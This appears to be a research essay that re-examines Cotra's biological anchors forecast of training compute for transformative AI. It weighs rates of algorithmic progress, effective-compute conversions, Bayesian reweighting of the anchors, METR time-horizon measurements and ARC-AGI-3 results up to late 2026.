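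The largest training runs may be growing more slowly than they used to. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from Grok 4 would have led to a run of 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that month. Developers may have trained larger models without revealing it, or they may have found better uses for their chips.

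### The share that goes to reinforcement learning

One such use is reinforcement learning after pretraining. Most of its compute goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, and the rest into adjusting the parameters afterwards. The GPT-3 run, on which Cotra based much of her thinking, did not include reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning took a small share of training compute in the first reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million that V3 had taken. Six months after R1's release, xAI presented Grok 4 with a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. The split for the leading 2026 models isn't public.

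This shift explains how a newer model can need less compute than an older one. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI could gain more by giving a smaller model extra reinforcement learning than by pretraining a bigger one. It expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6, because scaling up reinforcement learning adds more to the total as its share of the run grows. Tripling it adds only 10% to a run's compute when it starts at 5% of the run, but doubles the compute when it starts at half. GPT-6 Astra was indeed OpenAI's largest run.

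### How fast have algorithms improved?

The second number is harder to measure, because nobody retrains old designs at modern scale. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) avoided this problem by using a low target, the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match it on the same collection of images. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for most of her forecast, with efficiency doubling about every 2.5 years.

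The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues. The paper fits a scaling law to more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, in which each unit of compute and data counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

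A statistical fit like this can't show where the gains came from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) investigated this by removing innovations from small models one at a time and measuring how much efficiency the models lost. These experiments explained a gain of less than one order of magnitude, while the historical estimate was more than four. Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and from training smaller models on more data, two changes whose benefit grows with scale. Together they made up 88% of the gain that the paper could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If the total is four orders of magnitude, everything else contributed about half of one, or a factor of three.

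*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found a similar pattern in a small language model. Some innovations helped at every scale tested. Others, which are useful in large models, had no effect at small scale or made the model slightly worse. These all changed the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

Developers had already adopted the transformer by 2020, so a conversion to 2020 terms shouldn't include its contribution to the threefold average. The average may therefore overstate progress between 2020 and 2023. But the study's data end before reasoning models appeared, so the average also excludes any gains from reinforcement learning since then.

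The choice of models can also bias the result. Researchers can only use models whose compute they know, and since 2023 these have mostly not been the strongest ones. Estimating the missing compute from benchmark scores would be circular, because that method has to assume an efficiency. Epoch AI calibrated its curve on models at least as efficient as Llama 3, and it didn't apply the curve to Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer and the estimate would probably have been too high. Small models that learn from the output of larger ones add another bias. The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so the small model's training looks more efficient than it was.

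Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover all improvements in training, including better data, but its interval is wide, so the newer evidence has settled little.

### Converting a 2025 run

The conversion itself is simple:

eFLOP = physical FLOP × g^(year of the run − base year)

Here g is the yearly gain in efficiency. A 2025 run of 5e26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, gives very different results depending on g:

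| Assumed growth in efficiency | Gain from 2020 to 2025 | eFLOP in 2020 terms | eFLOP in 2022 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 4 | 2e27 | 1e27 |
| Doubles every 16 months (image classifiers) | 13 | 7e27 | 2e27 |
| Triples every year (language models to 2023) | 243 | 1e29 | 1e28 |
| Grows tenfold every year (Epoch AI's later guess) | 100,000 | 5e31 | 5e29 |

Cotra's combined median of 1e35 FLOP is nearly eight orders of magnitude above the first figure in 2020 terms, but just over three above the last. If her requirement and her rate of progress are right, the 2025 models were hardly closer to transformative AI than their raw FLOP suggested.

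Moving the base year from 2020 to 2022 lowers the run's figure and the requirement by the same factor. If efficiency triples every year, 1e35 FLOP in 2020 terms becomes about 1e34 in 2022 terms, and the run falls short by a factor of about 800,000 either way. The gap comes out wrong if the two figures use different base years. Barnett's personal estimate centred on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. In 2023 terms the 5e26 run counts as 4.5e27, which is too small by a factor of about 22,000. Comparing his estimate with the run's 1e29 in 2020 terms would make that factor appear to be about 800.

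### Why there may be no single multiplier

All of these conversions assume that 2020 methods would produce the same model if given enough extra compute. The amount of extra compute needed depends on the size of the training run, and the clearest example is the balance between parameters and data.

Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, developers should make the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset only 1.9 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute. Scaling up GPT-3 this way to 1e29 FLOP would give a model with nearly 2e15 parameters trained on only about 9 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 3.1 used. DeepMind's Chinchilla law, extrapolated far beyond the range of its experiments, implies that a run with a good balance of model size and data could reach the same prediction error with about 2e26 FLOP, roughly 500 times less compute. For GPT-3 itself, the same calculation gives only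 a threefold reduction.

Under Davidson's definition of the requirement, this gain probably shouldn't count toward the multiplier as progress since 2020. The definition gives the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the extra compute. DeepMind published the better recipe only two years later, so those experts would probably have found it, which would make it part of the base year's algorithms. Someone who followed the 2020 advice literally would instead value a 2e26 run at 1e29 eFLOP for its better balance alone.

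How developers measure progress matters for the same reason. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, so each gain reflects the scale at which the company was working at the time. Multiplying six years of these gains together gives one estimate of total progress. Training a GPT-3-sized model with 2026 methods would probably give a smaller estimate, and running 2020 methods at 2026 scale would give a third. All three are valid, but a forecaster who wants to know how much compute transformative AI would take with 2020 methods needs the third, which nobody has measured.

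Efficiency also differs between tasks, even for the same pair of models. The AI company Magic compared its training recipe with those of open models by measuring how well the resulting models predict text they haven't seen. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro with 48 times less compute on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on mathematical reasoning. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the gains are 47, 35 and 15 times. Magic's advantage over DeepSeek is largest in mathematics, but its advantage over Nvidia is smallest there. The most likely reason is that the companies chose different training data, perhaps with more mathematics in Nvidia's case.

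Reinforcement learning raises a deeper difficulty, because it changes what a model can do without making it better at predicting text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's record of pretraining loss, the prediction error after the first stage of training. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. He set it beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. These are some of the figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

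| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by pretraining loss, o3 has hardly more effective compute than GPT-4o. But its capability score puts it far ahead of both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than the other two. Part of o3's lead comes from the extra computation it uses when answering. Still, a large improvement in pretraining didn't get OpenAI to the same score with GPT-4.5. Matching o3 with 2020-style pretraining would take a much larger run than GPT-4.5's, and possibly no run that developers had the money and text for would be enough. In that case, the formula would still return a finite number of eFLOP for o3, but that number wouldn't describe any 2020-style run that could have produced it.

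The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has run into this problem in its own forecasting model. It notes that effective compute has a value only once someone chooses a measure of capability, and that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The group still uses effective compute in the model, but its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default.

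### Where the 2026 frontier lies

For a rough comparison with the old estimates, this report assumes that a frontier model in 2026 uses 5e26 FLOP of physical compute, which is between Anthropic's figure of under 1e26 and the rough calculation of 8e26 for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming less physical compute wouldn't necessarily lower the effective compute. If a Claude model matches a rival on some measure of ability, and the rival used five times as many FLOP, then the two have the same effective compute on that measure and the Claude model's algorithms are five times as efficient.

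Cotra's original rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling of efficiency every 2.5 years, now looks too slow. A 2026 Claude model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP used less than five times the compute of GPT-4. At Cotra's rate, better algorithms would multiply that by about 2.6, so effective compute would have grown at most 13-fold. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, raw compute alone grew 70-fold. It's hard to believe that so small a gain separates GPT-4 from models that can work on software for hours without help.

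The low end of Epoch AI's interval is a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every year. That gives a 64-fold gain since 2020 and puts the 2026 frontier at 3e28 eFLOP. Tripling every year gives 4e29 eFLOP. If efficiency tripled each year until 2023 and then grew tenfold a year, which would fit both the older measurements and Epoch AI's later guess, the frontier is at about 1e31 eFLOP. Tenfold growth every year since 2020 would give 5e32 eFLOP, but that conflicts with the measured rate up to 2023. A plausible range for the 2026 frontier is therefore 3e28 to 1e31 eFLOP with 2020 algorithms.

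## What follows from training runs passing the lifetime anchor?

Cotra's central estimate is that a human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP by the age of 32. Developers had passed that figure by 2022 at the latest, when Google released PaLM, a language model that Epoch AI estimates took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train. PaLM wasn't transformative, but this is only weak evidence against the lifetime anchor, because Cotra had centred it much higher, on 1e27 FLOP, or 1e28 after her discount for compute that companies could already afford.

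### Physical and effective compute

In physical FLOP, no known training run has reached either median. Grok 4 used 5e26 FLOP, which is half of the lower median (1e27) and a twentieth of the higher one (1e28). By outsiders' guesses, one or two 2026 models may have come close to 1e27, but most of Anthropic's models used less than a tenth of that. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2020, one would reach 1e28 around mid-2027.

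However, Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so they should be compared with effective compute. By that measure, the plausible range for the 2026 frontier, 3e28 to 1e31 eFLOP, lies entirely above 1e28. Grok-3 was probably the first model to cross that level, in February 2025. Its 4.6e26 FLOP count as 1.5e28 if efficiency had doubled every year since 2020, and as 1.1e29 if it had tripled. On the same assumptions, Llama 3.1 405B, released the previous summer, comes to between 6e26 and 3e27.

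Only very slow algorithmic progress would change this. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to double every 3.5 years. At that rate, the anchor's median would still be about 3e27 physical FLOP in 2026, six times the compute of Grok 4's training run. But models have improved so much since GPT-4 that even her faster rates for the other anchors, a doubling every two to three years, seem too slow.

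### Ruling out the low end

Suppose developers have trained models with effective compute c and none of them is transformative. Each anchor then loses the part of its distribution that lies below c:

New weight of anchor i = w_i × P_i(R > c) / Σ_j [w_j × P_j(R > c)]

R is the requirement, w_i is the anchor's old weight, and P_i(R > c) is the probability of a requirement above c under that anchor. The sum in the denominator covers all the hypotheses, including the hypothesis that no anchor is enough, so the new weights add up to 100%.

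If c is 1e28, the lifetime anchor's median, the anchor loses half its distribution and its weight falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the other hypotheses lose nothing, the total is 97.5%, and dividing by that gives the lifetime anchor 2.6%. The new overall median is the old 51.25th percentile, because half of the remaining 97.5% lies above that point. Near the middle of Cotra's distribution, each order of magnitude contains very roughly 7% of the probability, so the median rises by about a fifth of an order of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

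This calculation starts from 1e28 rather than 1e27 because Cotra's discount had already removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor, and she accounted for that loss when she set the weight at 5%. Applying the formula to her original, undiscounted distribution while keeping the 5% counts the same evidence twice. She also learned less than one might think from the runs that climbed from 1e23 to 1e27 eFLOP, because in 2020 she had already partly assumed they would fail.

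The other anchors have tails below 1e28, and the short-horizon anchor's tail is large enough to matter. The table accounts for these tails by treating every anchor as a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, which is about the spread that the losses from Cotra's discount imply. This approximates her distributions and ignores the discount's effect on their shape.

| Hypothesis | Cotra's weight | If nothing below 1e28 is enough | If nothing below 1e31 is enough |
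|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 19% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Not enough | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Overall median (FLOP) | 1.6e35 | 9e35 | 1e37 |

The median can only go up, because the evidence rules out only the lowest compute requirements. With a cutoff of 1e28, it rises by less than one order of magnitude. With a cutoff of 1e31, the top of the plausible range for 2026, it rises by nearly two, and most of that rise comes from the short- and medium-horizon anchors. The lifetime anchor had too little weight to affect the median much. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result for a more drastic change, in which removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely alters the model's estimates.

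The formula also assumes that developers would have succeeded by now if c had been enough. But Cotra's definition of the requirement gives researchers two to five years to try, and less than two years have passed since Grok-3. The formula can allow for this by multiplying the weight that each distribution puts below c by ε, the probability that developers would have failed so far even with enough compute. If ε is a half, the lifetime anchor in the simple example keeps a weight of 3.8% instead of 2.6%. ε should fall as developers make more attempts, and Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

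### Learning from what the models can do

So far the calculation treats GPT-3 and a 2026 model as the same observation: neither is transformative. That throws away most of what people have learned since 2020. If models at this level of compute are much more capable than the expensive anchors led one to expect, weight should move toward the cheap ones. Writing K for the abilities observed so far:

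New odds (cheap : expensive) = old odds × P(K | cheap) / P(K | expensive)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of two in favor of the lifetime anchor would return its weight to about 5%, cancelling what it lost when runs passed 1e28. A ratio of ten would raise its weight to 22%, but the overall median, in the approximation used for the table, would still be 4e34, only four times lower than where it started. The median falls much further if the short-horizon anchor gets the same ratio. With a ratio of three for both, the two anchors hold 43% of the weight and the median is 3e34. With a ratio of ten, they hold 71% and the median falls to about 1e33. Recent capabilities therefore lower the requirement by several orders of magnitude only if they favor short horizons, since favoring the lifetime anchor alone has little effect.

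Nobody knows what ratio to use, because the anchors give almost no basis for predicting what models that fall short of the requirement can do. Cotra acknowledged in 2022 that her framework could compare a model's size with an animal's brain, but that she didn't know how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for millennia to write code.

Llama 3.1 405B turned out to be close to her example. It performs about 8e11 FLOP per token, or 4e12 per subjective second at five tokens a second. Cotra's figures imply about 1e12 for a mouse and 1e16 for a transformative model, so Llama is at about four times the mouse figure. It writes working code after training on 15.6 trillion tokens. The long-horizon anchor gave no reason to expect or rule out that result from a mouse-sized model trained on a large part of the internet. It estimates the training compute for a model 2,500 times larger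 that can learn a new skill over months.

The 2020 report contains, at most, a very loose test of its framework. Cotra said the framework predicted that models of the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what she saw. She also thought that neural networks trained on short-horizon problems, with techniques much like those of 2020, could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable labor or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service, scheduling, routine coding and looking up papers. She expected this even though she gave most of her weight to anchors above the short-horizon one, so the arrival of useful coding assistants hardly helps distinguish between the anchors.

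Few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from a handful of examples, is weaker evidence for the low-compute anchors than some readers thought, because bees can learn from a few examples too. A more informative test is whether models can do things that should require a lot of compute if the high-compute anchors are right, such as completing long projects or mastering an unfamiliar skill quickly.

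### Was the lifetime anchor discounted too heavily?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind *AI 2027*, thought progress after 2020 had made the lifetime anchor more likely and that Cotra had discounted it too much. She gave it 5%, which had puzzled him from the start because she had already raised the anchor by three orders of magnitude to account for what evolution gives a baby. As a naive alternative, he suggested spreading 85% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude between the compute of the day and the evolution anchor's 1e41. Each would get about 5%, and the region around the lifetime anchor would get about 25%.

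Comparing 25% with 5% exaggerates the disagreement, because the other anchors also put some probability below 1e29. In the bell-curve approximation, Cotra's whole distribution has about 13% there, against 25% for the even spread. The even spread has also lost more probability since then. Passing 1e28 eFLOP without transformative AI removes 20 of its 25 percentage points, and each further order of magnitude without it raises the median by half an order of magnitude.

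Kokotajlo's objection to Cotra's discount now looks stronger. The discount relied on companies not having already paid for a transformative model. GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP, which would have cost about $210 million at Cotra's 2020 prices. Better algorithms account for some of its ability, but companies had plainly not trained very valuable models that they could have afforded, so their inaction in 2020 was weaker evidence than she supposed. Developers have since done the runs, so below about 1e28 eFLOP, forecasters no longer need to infer anything from what companies chose not to train. Correcting the old discount therefore does little to make the anchor more plausible in that range.

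Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went further than Kokotajlo in putting numbers on this. His *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 10% in his best guess and 16% in an aggressive version. He called the discount "too radical" and thought a model like GPT-5 could conceivably be transformative, though this wasn't his median view. In December 2023 he added that he put substantial probability on AI being able to automate most current jobs before 2026. GPT-5 was released in 2025 but did not transform the economy, and most people still had their jobs at the start of 2026.

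Those were possibilities rather than predictions, so their failure counts only mildly against him. His more important change was to model size. Cotra assumed ten times the brain's computing speed, while Hobbhahn assumed about a third of it, partly because people can't learn from as much data as a machine can or split their learning across many copies. By Cotra's rule of thumb, a model ten times smaller needs about a hundred times less training compute, so his change lowers all three neural-network anchors by about three orders of magnitude. That shifts the overall median far more than tripling the lifetime anchor's weight does.

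### Why evolution didn't produce clever mice

Defenders of the anchors that require more compute can also argue from evolution, without relying on benchmarks. Brains use a lot of energy, so a tiny-brained animal that could plan and reason like a person would have a great advantage. Yet over hundreds of millions of years, and across vast numbers of bees and mice, evolution produced general intelligence only in a large brain. If a small network were enough, evolution must have missed an easy improvement, even though human engineers usually do worse than evolution. Cotra used a version of this argument to doubt that a model much smaller than a brain could prove the lifetime anchor right.

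The argument applies only to small models. The lifetime anchor could also be right if a brain-sized model learned about as efficiently as a child, and evolution did produce brains that learn that efficiently. But developers have made progress by training models that are small by Cotra's standards on enormous amounts of data. By her method, GPT-3's training text amounted to 100 human lifetimes of experience, and Llama 3.1's amounts to about 5,000. The relevant comparison is therefore with small-brained animals.

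Evolution could not have produced a small brain with expert knowledge, even if such a brain would have worked. A mouse lives for about two years, and Llama's training text would fill roughly 80,000 mouse lifetimes. A mouse also couldn't inherit the knowledge in such a network, because the mouse genome holds about 750 megabytes, while Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The absence of such brains in nature is therefore hardly evidence that they wouldn't work.

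Quintin Pope gives a related reason to distrust analogies with evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, where he argues against the idea that AI abilities will leap suddenly because human ones did. He calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, assuming a conservative two updates a second, while evolution makes one. If people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Much of what people can do comes from this accumulated knowledge. Mice have nothing comparable, but language models get a great deal of it from their training text.

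An efficient way of learning, by contrast, might fit in a small genome and would pay off within a short life. A mouse that could master new problems as a person does would benefit enormously, so evolution's failure to find such a method for small brains is evidence that it requires a large brain, or at least that it is hard to find. The argument therefore keeps most of its force if transformative AI has to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but loses most of that force if broad expertise from training is enough, as Cotra came to think by 2022 for AI that automates AI research.

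### If current models already count

This assumes that no existing model is transformative. If one is, the requirement is at most c, and P_i(R > c) in the formula becomes P_i(R ≤ c). With c at 1e28, the lifetime anchor's weight then rises to 26% and the short-horizon anchor's to 48%, while the evolution anchor's falls to almost zero.

Current models clearly don't meet the standard in Cotra's 2020 report, which associated transformative AI with world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. A weaker standard, such as making more than 5% of valuable labor much more efficient, might already be within reach, but Cotra expected models to meet it long before they became transformative. Adopting it would lower the compute requirement by redefining transformative AI, and she didn't intend her distributions to estimate the compute needed under that definition.

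A model that is good enough but hasn't had time to change the world is harder to rule out. Cotra's definition concerns the effect of many copies once they are running, and Hobbhahn guessed that a transformative economic effect could come up to four years after there is enough compute. Slow growth in 2026 therefore doesn't completely rule out the models released that year. In the bell-curve approximation, Cotra's distribution originally gave about a 10% chance that the requirement was below 1e28. Someone who still thinks there is a 10% chance that runs of that size were enough has no reason to change her median.

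## Do models that finish tasks lasting hours favour the cheaper anchors?

The medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors differ by seven orders of magnitude, entirely because the anchors assume different effective horizon lengths. Since 2024, models have gone from completing tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take hours or days. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this progress about which horizon length is right.

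Cotra expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. She thought that, without clever tricks, the horizon for training that ability would be about as long as a person takes to learn the average skill the model practises on. This raised her median horizon to several hours.

### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The tasks are self-contained problems from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

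METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where there is no reliable time, METR uses an estimate. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

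P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which predicted success is 80%, and it can be far shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 96% success on one-minute tasks and about 22% on tasks that take a 40-hour week.

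A model can succeed consistently on some tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
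| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current figures may differ. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours. By March she thought that guess was much too low.

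By then the suite was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

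ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Each doubling of the horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks get barely harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so part of the rise from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes was easy.

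The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026) uses internal data from two AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are far too long for real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon on tasks inside Google. But even a fortyfold error is small compared with the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's anchors. The bigger problem is that METR and Cotra mean different things by "horizon".

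### Two kinds of horizon

Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a model has to run during training for each data point it learns from, whereas METR's time horizon is the length of task the finished model can complete in tests. A model trained with a short effective horizon length can still have a long time horizon if it can combine the skills it practised in short stretches to complete long tasks.

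Another difference is that METR counts the working time of a human expert, while Cotra counts the subjective time of the model. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person, partly because they take fewer steps. For example, an agent can often write a program in one go, where a person would build it up gradually.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes someone who is already an expert. This leaves out the years spent becoming an expert, and Cotra expected long horizons mainly because of the need to learn new skills. A model that finishes a 12-hour task may be using only skills it already had from training.

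### One result, two readings

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor. Existing models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and they aren't artificial general intelligence.

The short-horizon anchor assumes that a network with 3e14 parameters becomes transformative after training on data points of about 32 seconds each. It doesn't claim that AI becomes transformative once it can work for a few seconds at a time, so models that work for hours without being transformative don't refute it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has trained a network that large. Llama 3.1 405B has about 740 times fewer parameters. The failure of large training runs to produce transformative AI does count against the anchor, and the earlier calculation has already lowered its weight for that, to between 13% and 17%.

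Alexander also doubts that transformative AI needs a horizon of years. Most human projects can be split into shorter tasks, and he suggests that the average employee of an AI company may stay less than a year. This is a good reason to think that long projects don't need workers with equally long horizons. But each new employee has to learn the project before being much use, so the example doesn't show that efficient learning is unnecessary.

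The same results can also support the anchors that require less compute. Nearly all the data points in a language model's training are next-token predictions, which have a horizon of about one subjective second. If that kind of training produces models that work for hours, long tasks may need very little long-horizon training.

The choice between these readings changes the overall median by a factor of about 200. In the bell-curve approximation used earlier, Cotra's distribution has a median of 9e35 FLOP after runs passed 1e28 FLOP. Deleting the short-horizon anchor raises that median to about 1e37, while tripling the anchor's odds gives it 38% of the weight and lowers the median to about 5e34.

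### How much of the training was long?

Reinforcement learning complicates the second reading. If a model attempts a programming task and gets a reward only at the end, the whole attempt is one data point. At five tokens per subjective second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens lasts 67 minutes, which falls within Cotra's medium-horizon range. Such training used a small share of the training compute for the first reasoning models, but about half for Grok 4.

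Even a large share changes the average horizon surprisingly little. Suppose a developer spends half the compute on predicting tokens and half on attempts that last an hour. The hour-long attempts use as much compute as the predictions but add very few data points, so the average amount of running time per data point only doubles. In general, if s is the share of compute that goes to long attempts:

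Average horizon ≈ pretraining horizon / (1 − s)

If long attempts take 90% of the compute, the average rises from one second to ten. They would have to take 99.997% for the average to reach the medium-horizon anchor's 32,000 seconds. Grok 4 was still a short-horizon run by this accounting.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot to what models can do even if its effect on the average is small. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss in Kaplan's figures, yet METR measured a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o and 2 hours for o3 on the same tasks. Better text prediction can't explain a difference that large, and most of it probably came from reinforcement learning and the long reasoning it taught o3 to do before acting. So the second reading needs qualifying, because short-horizon training seems to supply most of the skills but the model needs some longer training to combine them.

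The main uncertainty is how much longer models must train as tasks get longer. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). Some people had expected a sudden jump, and Greenblatt had thought that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour task horizons by that August. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 update, predicted that the faster growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of compute spending.

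That slowdown hadn't arrived by November, when horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. Developers may be getting longer horizons while long attempts make up roughly the same share of training, which would favor the anchors that require less compute. Or they may be raising that share and making the attempts longer, in which case the compute per data point is rising much as Cotra's formula implies. The published figures don't show which is happening.

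The type of task matters as well. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check an answer and reward it immediately. METR's original tasks can be checked and rewarded in the same way. Its November suite added some tasks that depend on judgment, including one that asked models to design evaluations METR could use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

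This is roughly what one would expect if horizon length matters. It can take months to learn whether a research direction was good, so a developer who trains on that outcome gets very few data points for a given amount of compute. Tripling the short-horizon anchor's odds therefore seems reasonable if transformative AI mainly has to write and test software, as in Cotra's 2022 picture of automated AI research. It seems generous if the AI also has to decide which research is worth doing.

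### Learning an unfamiliar game

None of this tests the ability that Cotra thought would take a lot of compute. Her first test for it, in 2022, was whether a model trained on other video games could learn a new one within a few hours. Her second was whether a model could do well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. She also hadn't seen anyone teach a language model a skill it definitely lacked through a long back-and-forth.

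She was strict about what counted. She rejected the example of a model that translates into French after seeing two examples, because it already knows both languages and a bilingual person would see the pattern at once. She also rejected EfficientZero, which needed about two hours of play to learn how each game worked. Most of what it learned was how things on the screen moved, which a person would work out in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds.

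Frontier models still fail the language test by a wide margin, since Llama 3.1's training text amounts to about 5,000 lifetimes of experience. The video-game test now has a close equivalent in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get a set of small turn-based games on a colored grid, without instructions, and have to discover what each action does, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The games avoid language and specialist knowledge. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low.

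*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the benchmark's games, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

This comes close to passing Cotra's first test. She allowed training on other games, so it wouldn't matter if OpenAI had trained the model on thousands of similar puzzles, as long as the test games were new to it. A model can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them, which is much more than recognizing a pattern in two examples.

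This result is consistent with Cotra's framework without any change to the long-horizon anchor, so it doesn't show that efficient learning takes less compute than she thought. People learn these games in minutes. If each data point is a ten-minute episode of learning, her formula gives about 8e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The plausible range for the 2026 frontier, 3e28 to 1e31 eFLOP, is already above that.

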